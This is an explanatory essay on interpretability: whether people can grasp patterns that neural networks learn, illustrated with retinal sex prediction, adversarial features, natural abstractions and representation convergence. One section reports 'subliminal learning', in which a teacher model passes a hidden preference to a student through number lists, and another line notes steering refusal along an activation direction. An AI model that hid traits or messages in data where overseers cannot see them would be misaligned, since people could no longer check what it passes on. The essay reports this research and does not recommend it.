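# Can Humans Understand the Patterns That AI Systems Discover? Interpretability, Animal Perception and Brain-Computer Interfaces

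## What it means for a machine-found pattern to be legible

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Networks play Go better than any person and predict how proteins fold, and no engineer knew how to program either skill by hand. During training, they learn regularities in their data and store them as numbers, not sentences. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean.

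People already knew some of the patterns that AI systems find. Others may be new to everyone, and how far people can come to understand those is an open question. Researchers have tried translating a network's internal states into words, teaching experts from examples, checking machine-made proofs, and turning unseen signals into sights, sounds or touches. Brain implants are a more speculative approach. Judging any of these approaches requires a criterion for success, and "understanding" is too vague to serve as one. Here, a pattern is legible to the extent that a person can grasp it at a stated level. The levels range from finding the pattern inside the machine to applying it in new cases.

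### How a network stores what it has learned

A hypothetical network sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Its inputs are how much redder and how much softer each tomato is than average. From these two measurements, it computes two new numbers.

- First number = 2 × redness − 1 × softness
- Second number = 1 × redness + 2 × softness

The multipliers (2, −1, 1 and 2) are the network's weights. Training sets them by making small adjustments to each one to reduce the network's errors, and afterwards they stay the same for every tomato. The two results form an activation, the list of numbers that a network holds at one point while processing an input, and each new tomato produces a new one.

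Tomato A has redness 2 and softness 1, which gives the activation (3, 4). Tomato B is a little red but hard, with redness 1 and softness −2, which gives (4, −3). Ripeness is represented by a combination of the two activation numbers, so using the first alone would wrongly rank B as riper than A. Multiplying the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 0. The pair (0.6, 0.8) is a direction, which can be drawn as an arrow pointing towards "riper" in the plane of all possible activations. The score, which mathematicians call a projection, measures how far along the arrow a tomato's activation lies. If the network outputs "ripe" whenever the score passes 2, the concept also marks out a region, which contains all the activations on one side of a line.

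Language models have activations of thousands of numbers and include non-linear steps that the tomato network leaves out, but researchers look for concepts in them in much the same way. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a direction can stand for a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers have found a direction for refusal, for example, and pushing a model's activations along it makes the model more or less likely to turn down a request. Other concepts have a different shape. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the days of the week lay around a circle, which the model used to do calendar arithmetic.

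A model may represent more concepts than its activation has numbers by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this, too, is a hypothesis. It would help explain why a single number inside a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

Most sets of activations one could pick out correspond to nothing the network does, so a direction or region has to meet further conditions to count as a representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three tests from Jacqueline Harding. First, the activation has to carry information about the property, so that one could read a tomato's ripeness from it. Second, the network has to use that information, so that removing it makes the sorting worse. Third, the activation has to be capable of misrepresenting the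 property. If a researcher copies the ripeness score of a ripe tomato into the processing of a hard one, the network should output "ripe". A representation is then a stable internal structure that tracks some regularity and takes part in the network's computation.

We can understand the tomato model fully from its weights. The score works out to twice the redness plus the softness, a rule that any grower could follow. Reading the weights isn't enough to understand a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the strange thing about the field, since researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat every run and change any number they like, yet still cannot say how the model does what it does.

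### Two overlapping circles

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew the usual picture of the problem in 2022, with two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces the picture and uses it to sort concepts. The overlap holds concepts that both have, and H minus M holds those that only people have. M minus H holds machine-only concepts, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Other authors call them alien or "xeno" concepts.

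In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) used the circles to describe two people from different cultures before applying them to machines. Her example was the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. Outsiders cannot understand it from a one-word translation. They have to expand their circle first by learning a good deal about Korean culture.

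Kim's example for machines is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Hewitt and colleagues place the general idea behind move 37 in M minus H. They present this as an intuition, and it should be treated as one, because finding a good move that strong players had not considered doesn't show that AlphaGo held one reusable concept behind it.

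Human and machine concepts also overlap less neatly than the drawing shows. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a single number inside one of its models tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call that number "sentiment" with a subscript M, because the machine's version probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has mapped. They expect the same of most concepts that people and machines seem to share.

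Much also hangs on the word "adequate". Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, and English makes do with one, but an English speaker can see the difference perfectly well. Pierucci and colleagues use the case to separate having a word from having a representation. A machine-only concept is one where the representation is missing, and not merely the label. (They also draw the diagram differently, with H as a part of M, since they care only about the contents of one model. Kim's overlapping circles leave room for human concepts that the model lacks.)

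### When a concept counts as alien

M minus H contains the machine concepts that people do not currently grasp. AlphaZero's chess concepts were initially in this set, but four grandmasters improved after studying them, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that the knowledge was "not beyond human grasp". Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore reserve the term "alien concept" for a machine-only concept that stays effectively untranslatable into human terms, even after effort, careful translation and good explanations.

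Under this definition, a researcher can show that a concept is not alien by translating it. Showing that a concept is alien is much harder, since a failure to translate it may only mean that nobody has yet found the right explanation. A concept might also be learnable without being translatable into words. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), a work of philosophy, considers an AI system that sorts things into a category for which human language has no predicate, simple or complex, and suggests that people might still learn the category if someone pointed to enough examples of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as fundamentally incomprehensible, so on their account such a concept presumably would not count as alien.

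They then conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour, and argue that interpretability depends on this. The conjecture would still hold if a model made many distinctions that no person will ever follow, as long as little of its behaviour depended on them. It would also hold if M minus H were very large, as long as people could learn the important parts.

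Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the general version the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, given enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue only that the field needs the weak form, because otherwise the limits of human understanding would stop researchers who set out to explain models. They acknowledge that they don't argue that either form is true, and they leave it to later work to determine which intelligences are "suitable" and how to measure "most".

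The idea that people can understand the patterns a model finds is still a bet. The track record of interpretability is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because most methods start with a concept that a person has named and then search the model for it. Barez and colleagues note that concepts that matter to a model's computation but don't match human categories remain underexplored.

### Grades of legibility

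A researcher who claims to understand a pattern inside a model might mean that she can locate it, which Pierucci and colleagues call designation. She can pick out the structure by a catalogue number, by its coordinates, or by a procedure that finds it again, even if she has no idea what it stands for.

She might mean that she can predict which inputs will make it appear.

A researcher can also interpret a pattern semantically, by saying in human concepts what it stands for. This often doesn't let her predict what the pattern will do. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation down into a handful of active parts called features, and a language model then writes a short description of each one. *DECODE* (2026) describes a known flaw, which is that a feature can seem to track a concept yet have arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. For example, a feature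 labeled "names of cities" might respond to every city except Paris. The label seems right, and checking that feature alone tends to miss the exception.

Finally, she may be able to apply the pattern to cases that nobody has worked through for her, which is what teachers normally mean by understanding.

Each grade needs its own evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes a similar point about a sentiment feature. The feature may predict a text's sentiment, let a researcher steer the model's tone, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and showing that it does one of these does not show that it does the others. Every grade also comes in degrees. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a far more exact description than someone who is curious about it.

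The grades of legibility can differ widely for the same pattern. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, and added one invented word to its vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the new word's numbers, until asking for "a [new word] answer" produced single-sentence replies. When they then asked the model for ten synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included the odd choice "lack".

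Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the wording had looked like a mistake. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The effect was even stronger in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model that had never been given the invented word. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

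Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. A person can locate this pattern because it depends on one ordinary word, roughly predict its effect (15.8 sentences is still a long way from one), and add the word to any new question to get a shorter answer. But they can't say what "lack" means to the model. Saying that it makes answers short describes the effect but doesn't explain why this word has it, or what else the model might treat as having the same meaning. A "lack" answer may simply be an answer that lacks things, though that reading comes easily only after one has seen the result.

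The paper describes the experiment as informal, and the use it demonstrates is limited, because the person operates the machine but has not learned to draw its distinction herself. Move 37 seems to have the opposite problem. Kim thinks Go players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it.

### Three things that could stand in the way

People may fail to grasp a machine-found pattern because they lack the necessary sense or concept, or because the pattern is too complex. People arguing about alien minds tend to confuse these three problems. The tomato network has none of them, so it helps to consider three altered versions of it, each with one of the problems.

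Suppose the network also measures the ultraviolet light that each tomato reflects, and its sorting depends on this. Growers cannot see ultraviolet, so the obstacle here is a missing sense. The human body has no suitable receptor for the signal that contains the pattern. Many machines take unusual inputs. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which register a chemical as the joint response over time of an array of gas sensors. Models trained on such signals may draw stable and useful distinctions for which people have no natural perceptual category. Pierucci and colleagues also cite Thomas Nagel, who argued in his essay on bats that a person could have objective knowledge of another creature and still be unable to imagine parts of its experience. Knowing about a signal may well be different from perceiving it, so a missing sense need not block every grade of legibility.

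Without ultraviolet, the network could still sort tomatoes by colour and softness into two groups that match nothing any grower has thought of. A grower can see and feel everything the network measures, but she lacks a category that would make the members of a group belong together. She is missing a concept, like an outsider who hears about *jeong*.

In the last version, every ingredient is familiar, but the rule has ten thousand of them, with exceptions to the exceptions. The grower understands each clause but cannot keep the whole rule in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the relevant human limits: memory, processing power, speed, bandwidth and attention. Pierucci and colleagues argue formally for machine-only concepts, but their argument rests mostly on an infinite idealisation. They grant that one could in principle describe any pattern in a real, finite network by listing every state that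 belongs to it. That list might be far too long for anyone to use.

The hardest of these distinctions to draw is between a missing concept and too much complexity. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, at cumbersome length, but they argue for new words because nobody can think or talk efficiently with a paragraph in place of "house". On that view, a missing concept is partly a problem of length, which a good new concept makes manageable. But a person could memorise the long description and still not see why its parts belong together. The three problems also have different remedies: an instrument or a display for a missing sense, teaching for a missing concept, and a shorter description, more time or better tools for thinking for excess complexity, though a real pattern may need all of these at once.

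## Patterns that models use and people do not see

Each altered tomato network had a single obstacle. With real networks, it is often hard to tell whether people lack a sense or a concept, face too much complexity, or had never thought to look. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is a well-documented case. Doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In 2018, researchers reported a neural network that could do it from a photograph.

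### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

The network learned from about 1.8 million photographs and reached an AUC of 0.97 in identifying sex. Here, the AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's. The network would rank about 97 in 100 such pairs correctly, compared with about 50 by guessing. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that it also estimated patients' ages with an average error of 3.26 years.

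Nobody could say what the network had picked up. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) collected ophthalmologists' guesses in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Most were anatomical, such as the shape of the blood vessels or the distance between the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. One guess was that the network was detecting traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it classified 82.9% of them correctly. However, the 2018 team had used the same collection, so this result couldn't rule out that both networks relied on a quirk of those photographs.

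Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tested a network on pictures from elsewhere. They were doctors who trained it without writing any code, and it got 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs right. On 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital with a different camera and sicker patients, it got 78.6%. Most of the drop came from eyes with a diseased fovea, where accuracy was 69.4%, against 85.4% for the rest. Mascara doesn't easily explain that difference, which suggests that some of the signal lies in or near the fovea. In one case, a person's reported sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network's answer matched the genes. (One case proves little.)

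Korot and colleagues also ran the network on 714 photographs they had set aside as too poor for a specialist to grade. It still got 77.0% right. They suspect it was responding to slight differences in pixel brightness, which people probably cannot see.

Later work has broadly upheld these results. Researchers on *The German National Cohort*, a large population study, trained simple networks on a new set of photographs and predicted sex about as well as earlier teams had. But accuracy depends heavily on whose eyes are photographed. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used a mixed population of clinic patients and reached an AUC of only 0.80 from photographs, compared with 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina.

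### From a prediction to something a person can measure

To find out where the signal was, Dieck and colleagues slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, did so in about half. Because a map like this gives only the signal's location, they had to guess what the signal was and test their guesses.

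One hypothesis was that the network detected a faint patchwork in women's retinas. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might create such a pattern. If the network relied on it, it should fail to recognise women with Turner syndrome as female, because they have a single X. It classified 33 of 36 photographs from these women as female, and the team dropped the idea. They then drew boxes around the optic disc and fovea in 15,000 pictures, but the sizes and positions of the boxes did not distinguish men from women.

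After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels differed between the sexes. They used this finding in an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 participants averaged 54%, slightly but reliably better than guessing, and the best scored around 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than other participants.

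Yamashita and colleagues measured features that doctors already knew how to describe, such as vessel angles, the colour around the optic disc and how oval the disc is. They then combined these in a regression, a weighted sum much like the tomato score, to predict sex. Women's discs were more oval, with a greener tint around them, and their vessels were closer to the fovea. With 42 measurements, the regression had an AUC of 0.80 in people over 40, 0.78 in people in their twenties and 0.63 in children with a mean age of eight and a half. (The team calls these figures accuracies.) In their 2026 study, they use the output as a continuous scale of how "feminine" a retina is and look for links with disease. They acknowledge that their measurements may miss some differences between the sexes.

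*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to turn the network's pattern into human knowledge. The team trained a network and made two kinds of picture from it. Some highlighted the regions that most affected its answer. Others were retinal photographs that an algorithm had altered to push the network's answer towards male or female. The algorithm tended to add thick, vessel-like tubes to the "male" versions. Such pictures are notoriously open to interpretation, and the team used them only as a source of ideas.

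They wrote down 14 hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. All these differences are small. Men averaged 349 junctions and women 333, while individuals of the same sex typically varied by more than 50.

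Finally, Delavari and colleagues taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, with one male and one female in each pair, and picked the male. Both groups began at chance and got about 66% right after about 15 minutes of teaching, which included practice with feedback.

Like an AUC, this test measures how often a judge correctly ranks a pair of eyes, one male and one female. The human and machine results are therefore on the same scale, although they come from different collections of photographs.

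| Who or what judged | Preparation | Correct pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 network | about 1.8 million photographs | 97 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 173,819 photographs | 93 |
| Network of Munk and colleagues, clinic patients | a collection of 135,667 photographs | 80 |
| Regression of Yamashita and colleagues, people over 40 | 42 measurements on 1,653 eyes | 80 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 photographs | 73 |
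| Ophthalmologists and novices, taught | about 15 minutes | 66 |
| Ophthalmologists and novices, untaught | none | 52 |

Delavari and colleagues consider their trained observers as good as their network, and suggest that people may have learned everything it had learned. But their network was weak and had been trained on a small dataset. The strongest networks get nearly all pairs right, and people have not acquired most of that ability.

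It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the network's pattern. The five features differ between men and women, so they carry information about sex, but nobody removed them from the photographs to check whether the network uses that information. The study also had no group that received practice and feedback without the explanation, so some of the improvement might have come from practice alone.

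Ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, which took professionals years to learn to do well. Researchers then identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, who quickly performed about as well as the professionals. At least part of the retinal pattern also seems to be hard to find but easy to learn once someone explains it.

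### Recorded race in X-rays

The preprint *Reading Race* (2021) reported that AI models can recognise a patient's race in medical images. Doctors cannot easily do this, and at the time no one knew of a reliable sign of race that a radiologist could look for.

The case resembles the retinal one, but the label is harder to interpret because a patient's race in a hospital record is a social classification. Models that predict it might be detecting something about bodies, or something about circumstances, such as which machine took the picture or how ill people were when they reached the hospital. High accuracy is compatible with either explanation. One way to separate them is to match the groups on everything else that could leave a trace. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) took this precaution in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal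 fundus images*. They selected 2,967 photographs of diabetic eyes so that the male and female patients matched in age, ethnicity and severity of disease.

The X-ray result matters more for patients than the retinal one, because a model built to find disease could use race without anyone noticing. *Reading Race* gives the extreme case of a model that misclassifies every Black patient. Radiologists checking its work would not catch this from the images, since they cannot see race in a scan and usually aren't given the patient's race. A hospital with records of patients' race could still find the problem by comparing the model's error rates between groups, but the comparison would not show what the model was responding to.

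### Robust and non-robust features

In the medical cases, researchers found patterns by accident or by training a model to predict an unusual label. Ordinary image classifiers may also rely on patterns that people do not see. The evidence comes from their errors on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. For example, when a photograph of a dog is altered this way, a person still sees the same dog, but the network outputs "cat".

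*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced these failures to the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as bugs in the networks. The paper divides the patterns that help a network classify images into robust and non-robust features. Both kinds are genuinely predictive on ordinary images, but a small alteration to the image can reverse a non-robust feature, while a robust feature still points to the right class.

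Suppose a network tells dogs from cats by adding two scores. Ear shape gives +10 for a dog and −10 for a cat. A texture too faint for a person to notice gives +0.5 for a dog and −0.5 for a cat, and the network multiplies this score by 40 because the texture is so reliable. A typical dog scores 10 + 40 × 0.5 = 30. If someone alters the image slightly, so that each feature shifts by 1 toward cat, the ear score only drops to 9, but the texture score flips to −0.5. The total is now 9 − 40 × 0.5 = −11, and the network outputs "cat". The texture did predict the animal, so the network made no error in learning to use it.

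To show that real networks work like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on images whose labels looked wrong to people. For each photograph in a training set, say of a dog, they picked a target class at random, say "cat". They altered the photograph slightly until an already trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Because they chose the targets at random, a picture's visibly dog-like features no longer helped to predict its label, and only the non-robust features did.

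They then trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified ordinary, correctly labeled pictures well. The faint changes that had fooled the old network must therefore have carried information that a network can use to recognize real cats. In a companion experiment, they built a training set containing only robust features, and a network trained on it in the usual way was harder to fool.

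Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans" and link this to the features' brittleness. Later researchers have disputed what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are related to things people recognise. A network might respond to a small part of a larger feature, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that predicts the class very well but is easy to alter. If so, people would already have the concept and would only need to learn how much weight the network gives to that part.

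*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are not real features because they are less useful than natural ones. If they were as useful, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, beyond doing well at the one classification task that produced them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a more limited objection. It accepts that non-robust features exist but argues that some adversarial examples don't use them. These "adversarial bugs" are blind spots in one set of weights, so there is no alien concept behind them to discover.

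The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether such features are real patterns or artefacts. If one photographer took all the dog pictures in a collection with a camera that left a faint grain, the grain would predict "dog" throughout the collection. A network trained on those pictures would then pass any test made of pictures from the same source. The relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features are more than a fault in one network, since a second network learned from them. But it cannot show by itself that the features belong to dogs and cats, because an artefact of the collection would pass the same test. To find out, a researcher has to test the network on pictures that other people took in other ways, as Korot and colleagues did with the Moorfields eye images.

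### A preference passed on through numbers

Data written by a model can also contain patterns that people cannot see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers then trained a second model, the student, on these lists, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cat" or gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

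Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model whose weights are public. Other researchers have since reported it in Gemma-3-4B, the small Google model from the "lack" experiment. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

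### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A person may see a pattern and still misunderstand it. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. About one in ten patients died. A hospital could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate models, but that the researchers decided against using them on patients.

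Another model, trained on the same data, had made the researchers wary. It was less accurate, but it produced rules that anyone could read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers took this to the doctors, who regard asthma as a serious risk factor. The doctors said the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatics tend to seek care sooner, and hospitals, knowing the danger, treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

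Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose that with ordinary care 20 in 100 asthmatics would die, against 10 in 100 other patients. Hospitals give asthmatics intensive care, so only 5 in 100 die. In the records, asthma then appears to halve the risk, and a model that learns this will make accurate predictions as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics this way. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics lose the intensive care and their risk goes back to 20 in 100.

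Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. The neural network had learned from the same records and may well have contained the same pattern, along with similar ones that nobody had thought to check for. The group chose logistic regression instead, which is also a weighted sum. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

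In later slides, Caruana (2022) lists more patterns of this sort from a readable model of pneumonia risk. Chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway all appeared to lower the risk. The risk also jumped at round-number ages, which he attributes to human habits and policies, since bodies do not change abruptly at those ages. He considers the unrepaired model a good one for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under current practice. A doctor choosing a treatment needs a different model, one that can predict what would happen if practice changed.

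So accuracy is enough only if the conditions that produced the data continue. To know whether they will, someone has to know why the pattern holds. In this case, the doctors supplied the reason from what they knew about hospitals. Even a skilled reading of the network's weights would not have revealed it, because it was not in the model.

### Which patterns came into view

Doctors could see the asthma rule as soon as a model expressed it in words, and none of the three obstacles applied. The rule was one line long and used only concepts the doctors already had.

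People can now see part of the retinal pattern. Vessel angles and branches were always visible in the photographs, and people could use them within minutes once someone had pointed them out. Researchers give different reasons why people cannot see the rest. Dieck and colleagues think that the network uses further features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us", which would mean that people lack the concepts to recognize them. Korot and colleagues argue that the pattern is too complex, because people cannot match a network that combines slight variations across billions of pixels. If some of those variations are also too faint for the eye, the obstacle is partly sensory, and a display that exaggerated the contrast might help. None of these studies distinguishes between the three explanations.

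*Reading Race* does not identify the signal in the X-rays, so it's too early to say what keeps people from seeing it. Non-robust features come closest to a missing sense, because people can easily point out a whisker or a nose but don't notice the changes that carry these features. The number lists are the strangest case, since readers can see every digit and know what a fondness for cats is, but being told that the trait is there doesn't help them find it.

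## Whether neural networks converge on human concepts

The patterns in the retinal photographs and the number lists attracted attention because they surprised people, so they are a poor guide to how common such patterns are. One reason to expect most of what networks learn to be familiar is that they learn about the same world as people do. If some ways of dividing up that world are much more useful than others, people and networks should arrive at similar concepts, and the two circles in Kim's picture would overlap almost entirely.

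### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this case as the natural abstraction hypothesis. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about them that matters to someone outside the room. According to the hypothesis, much of the world can be summarized in this way, and many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries because they need them to make predictions. If everyday concepts such as "tree" are summaries of this kind, a capable network should learn them too.

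Wentworth and David Lorell give part of the idea a mathematical form in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. It is "natural" over a set of parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, the parts are independent, so one part gives no further information about the others.
- Redundancy: each part on its own reveals the latent.

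Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Parts of the gas that are far apart have the same temperature, so the temperature can be determined from any one of them. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one part gives no further information about the state of another.

Coin flips can illustrate these conditions. Suppose a factory makes two types of coin, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Someone picks a coin without knowing its type, flips it 2,000 times and splits the results into two halves. While she doesn't know the type, seeing many heads in one half should make her expect many in the other. Once she knows the type, the first half tells her nothing more about the second. She can also work out the type from either half alone, because 1,000 flips of a 60% coin give about 600 heads and practically never fewer than 500. The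 coin's type is therefore a natural latent, to a very close approximation.

Most other variables fail. The total number of heads in all 2,000 flips fails because one half isn't enough to work it out. The type combined with the result of the first flip does make the halves independent, but you can't tell from the second half how the first flip came out.

Suppose Ana and Ben make identical predictions about the flips but use different latents. Ana's latent makes the two halves independent, and Ben can read his from either half. If Ana's latent left Ben's undetermined, she could read Ben's latent from the first half and learn something new about the second, which has to show the same value. But because her latent makes the halves independent, once she knows it she can learn nothing more about the second half from the first. So Ana's latent must determine Ben's. If both latents are natural, Ben's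 also determines Ana's by the same argument, and they can translate between the two without loss. For example, Ana might record "60% heads" where Ben records "three heads to every two tails". *Natural Latents* adds that, without further assumptions, no other kind of latent guarantees a translation.

If a human concept and a network's concept were both natural latents over the same parts, people could in principle translate the network's concept. But the theorem does not show that "tree" meets the conditions, or that the variables inside a trained network do. Whether the conditions hold also depends on how much information each part contains. With only five flips in each half, guessing the coin's type from the majority in one half is wrong about 32% of the time, so the redundancy condition fails.

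The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is a more serious limitation, because it is not met in the cases where people most want a translation. A grower who cannot see ultraviolet does not have the same observations as a network that detects it, and ophthalmologists do not make the same predictions as a network that identifies sex from a retina.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

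A more direct approach is to compare what different networks have learned. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as photographs and sentences. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, the data are the shadows and the world that produced them is the real thing.

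Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they place the same items close together, because each network arranges its activations in its own way and the numbers can't be compared directly. They give about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For a photograph of a lighthouse, they might list the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If two of those pictures have their captions on the second list, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The average over all the pictures is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for chance.

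Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more closely with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which researchers joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple conversion, and the combined network still worked.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks can search a wider range of solutions, so they are more likely to find the best one if it exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large ones from settling on different complicated ones.

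A mathematical argument supports the hypothesis in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under suitable conditions, the similarity they assign to a pair comes to match its pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance. If waves appear in 1% of scenes but in 8% of scenes with a lighthouse, the ratio is 8. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, the ratios would be the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

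Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when captions leave things out, as real captions do. A sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it's hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". The researchers also expect less convergence among systems built for a single narrow task, which may do well with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. This exception covers the retinal networks and AlphaGo.

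The evidence that bears most directly on human concepts concerns colour. In language models trained only on text, the distances between representations of colours closely match how different those colours look to people. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same layout from colours that occur together in photographs. A model without visual input can therefore recover part of the structure of human colour perception, presumably because that structure is reflected in what people write and photograph.

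The agreement was modest, however. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### How much of the convergence is real

Some measures, such as the widely used centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the pictures at once instead of only those among close neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such measures tend to rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

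One cause is width, the number of values in an activation. Some of these comparisons use up to eight times as many values as pictures, enough for two sets of random numbers to show some similarity by coincidence. Another cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a match by coincidence, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

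To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and set a threshold that the shuffled data would rarely pass. They then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.20.

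After this correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on one overall map.

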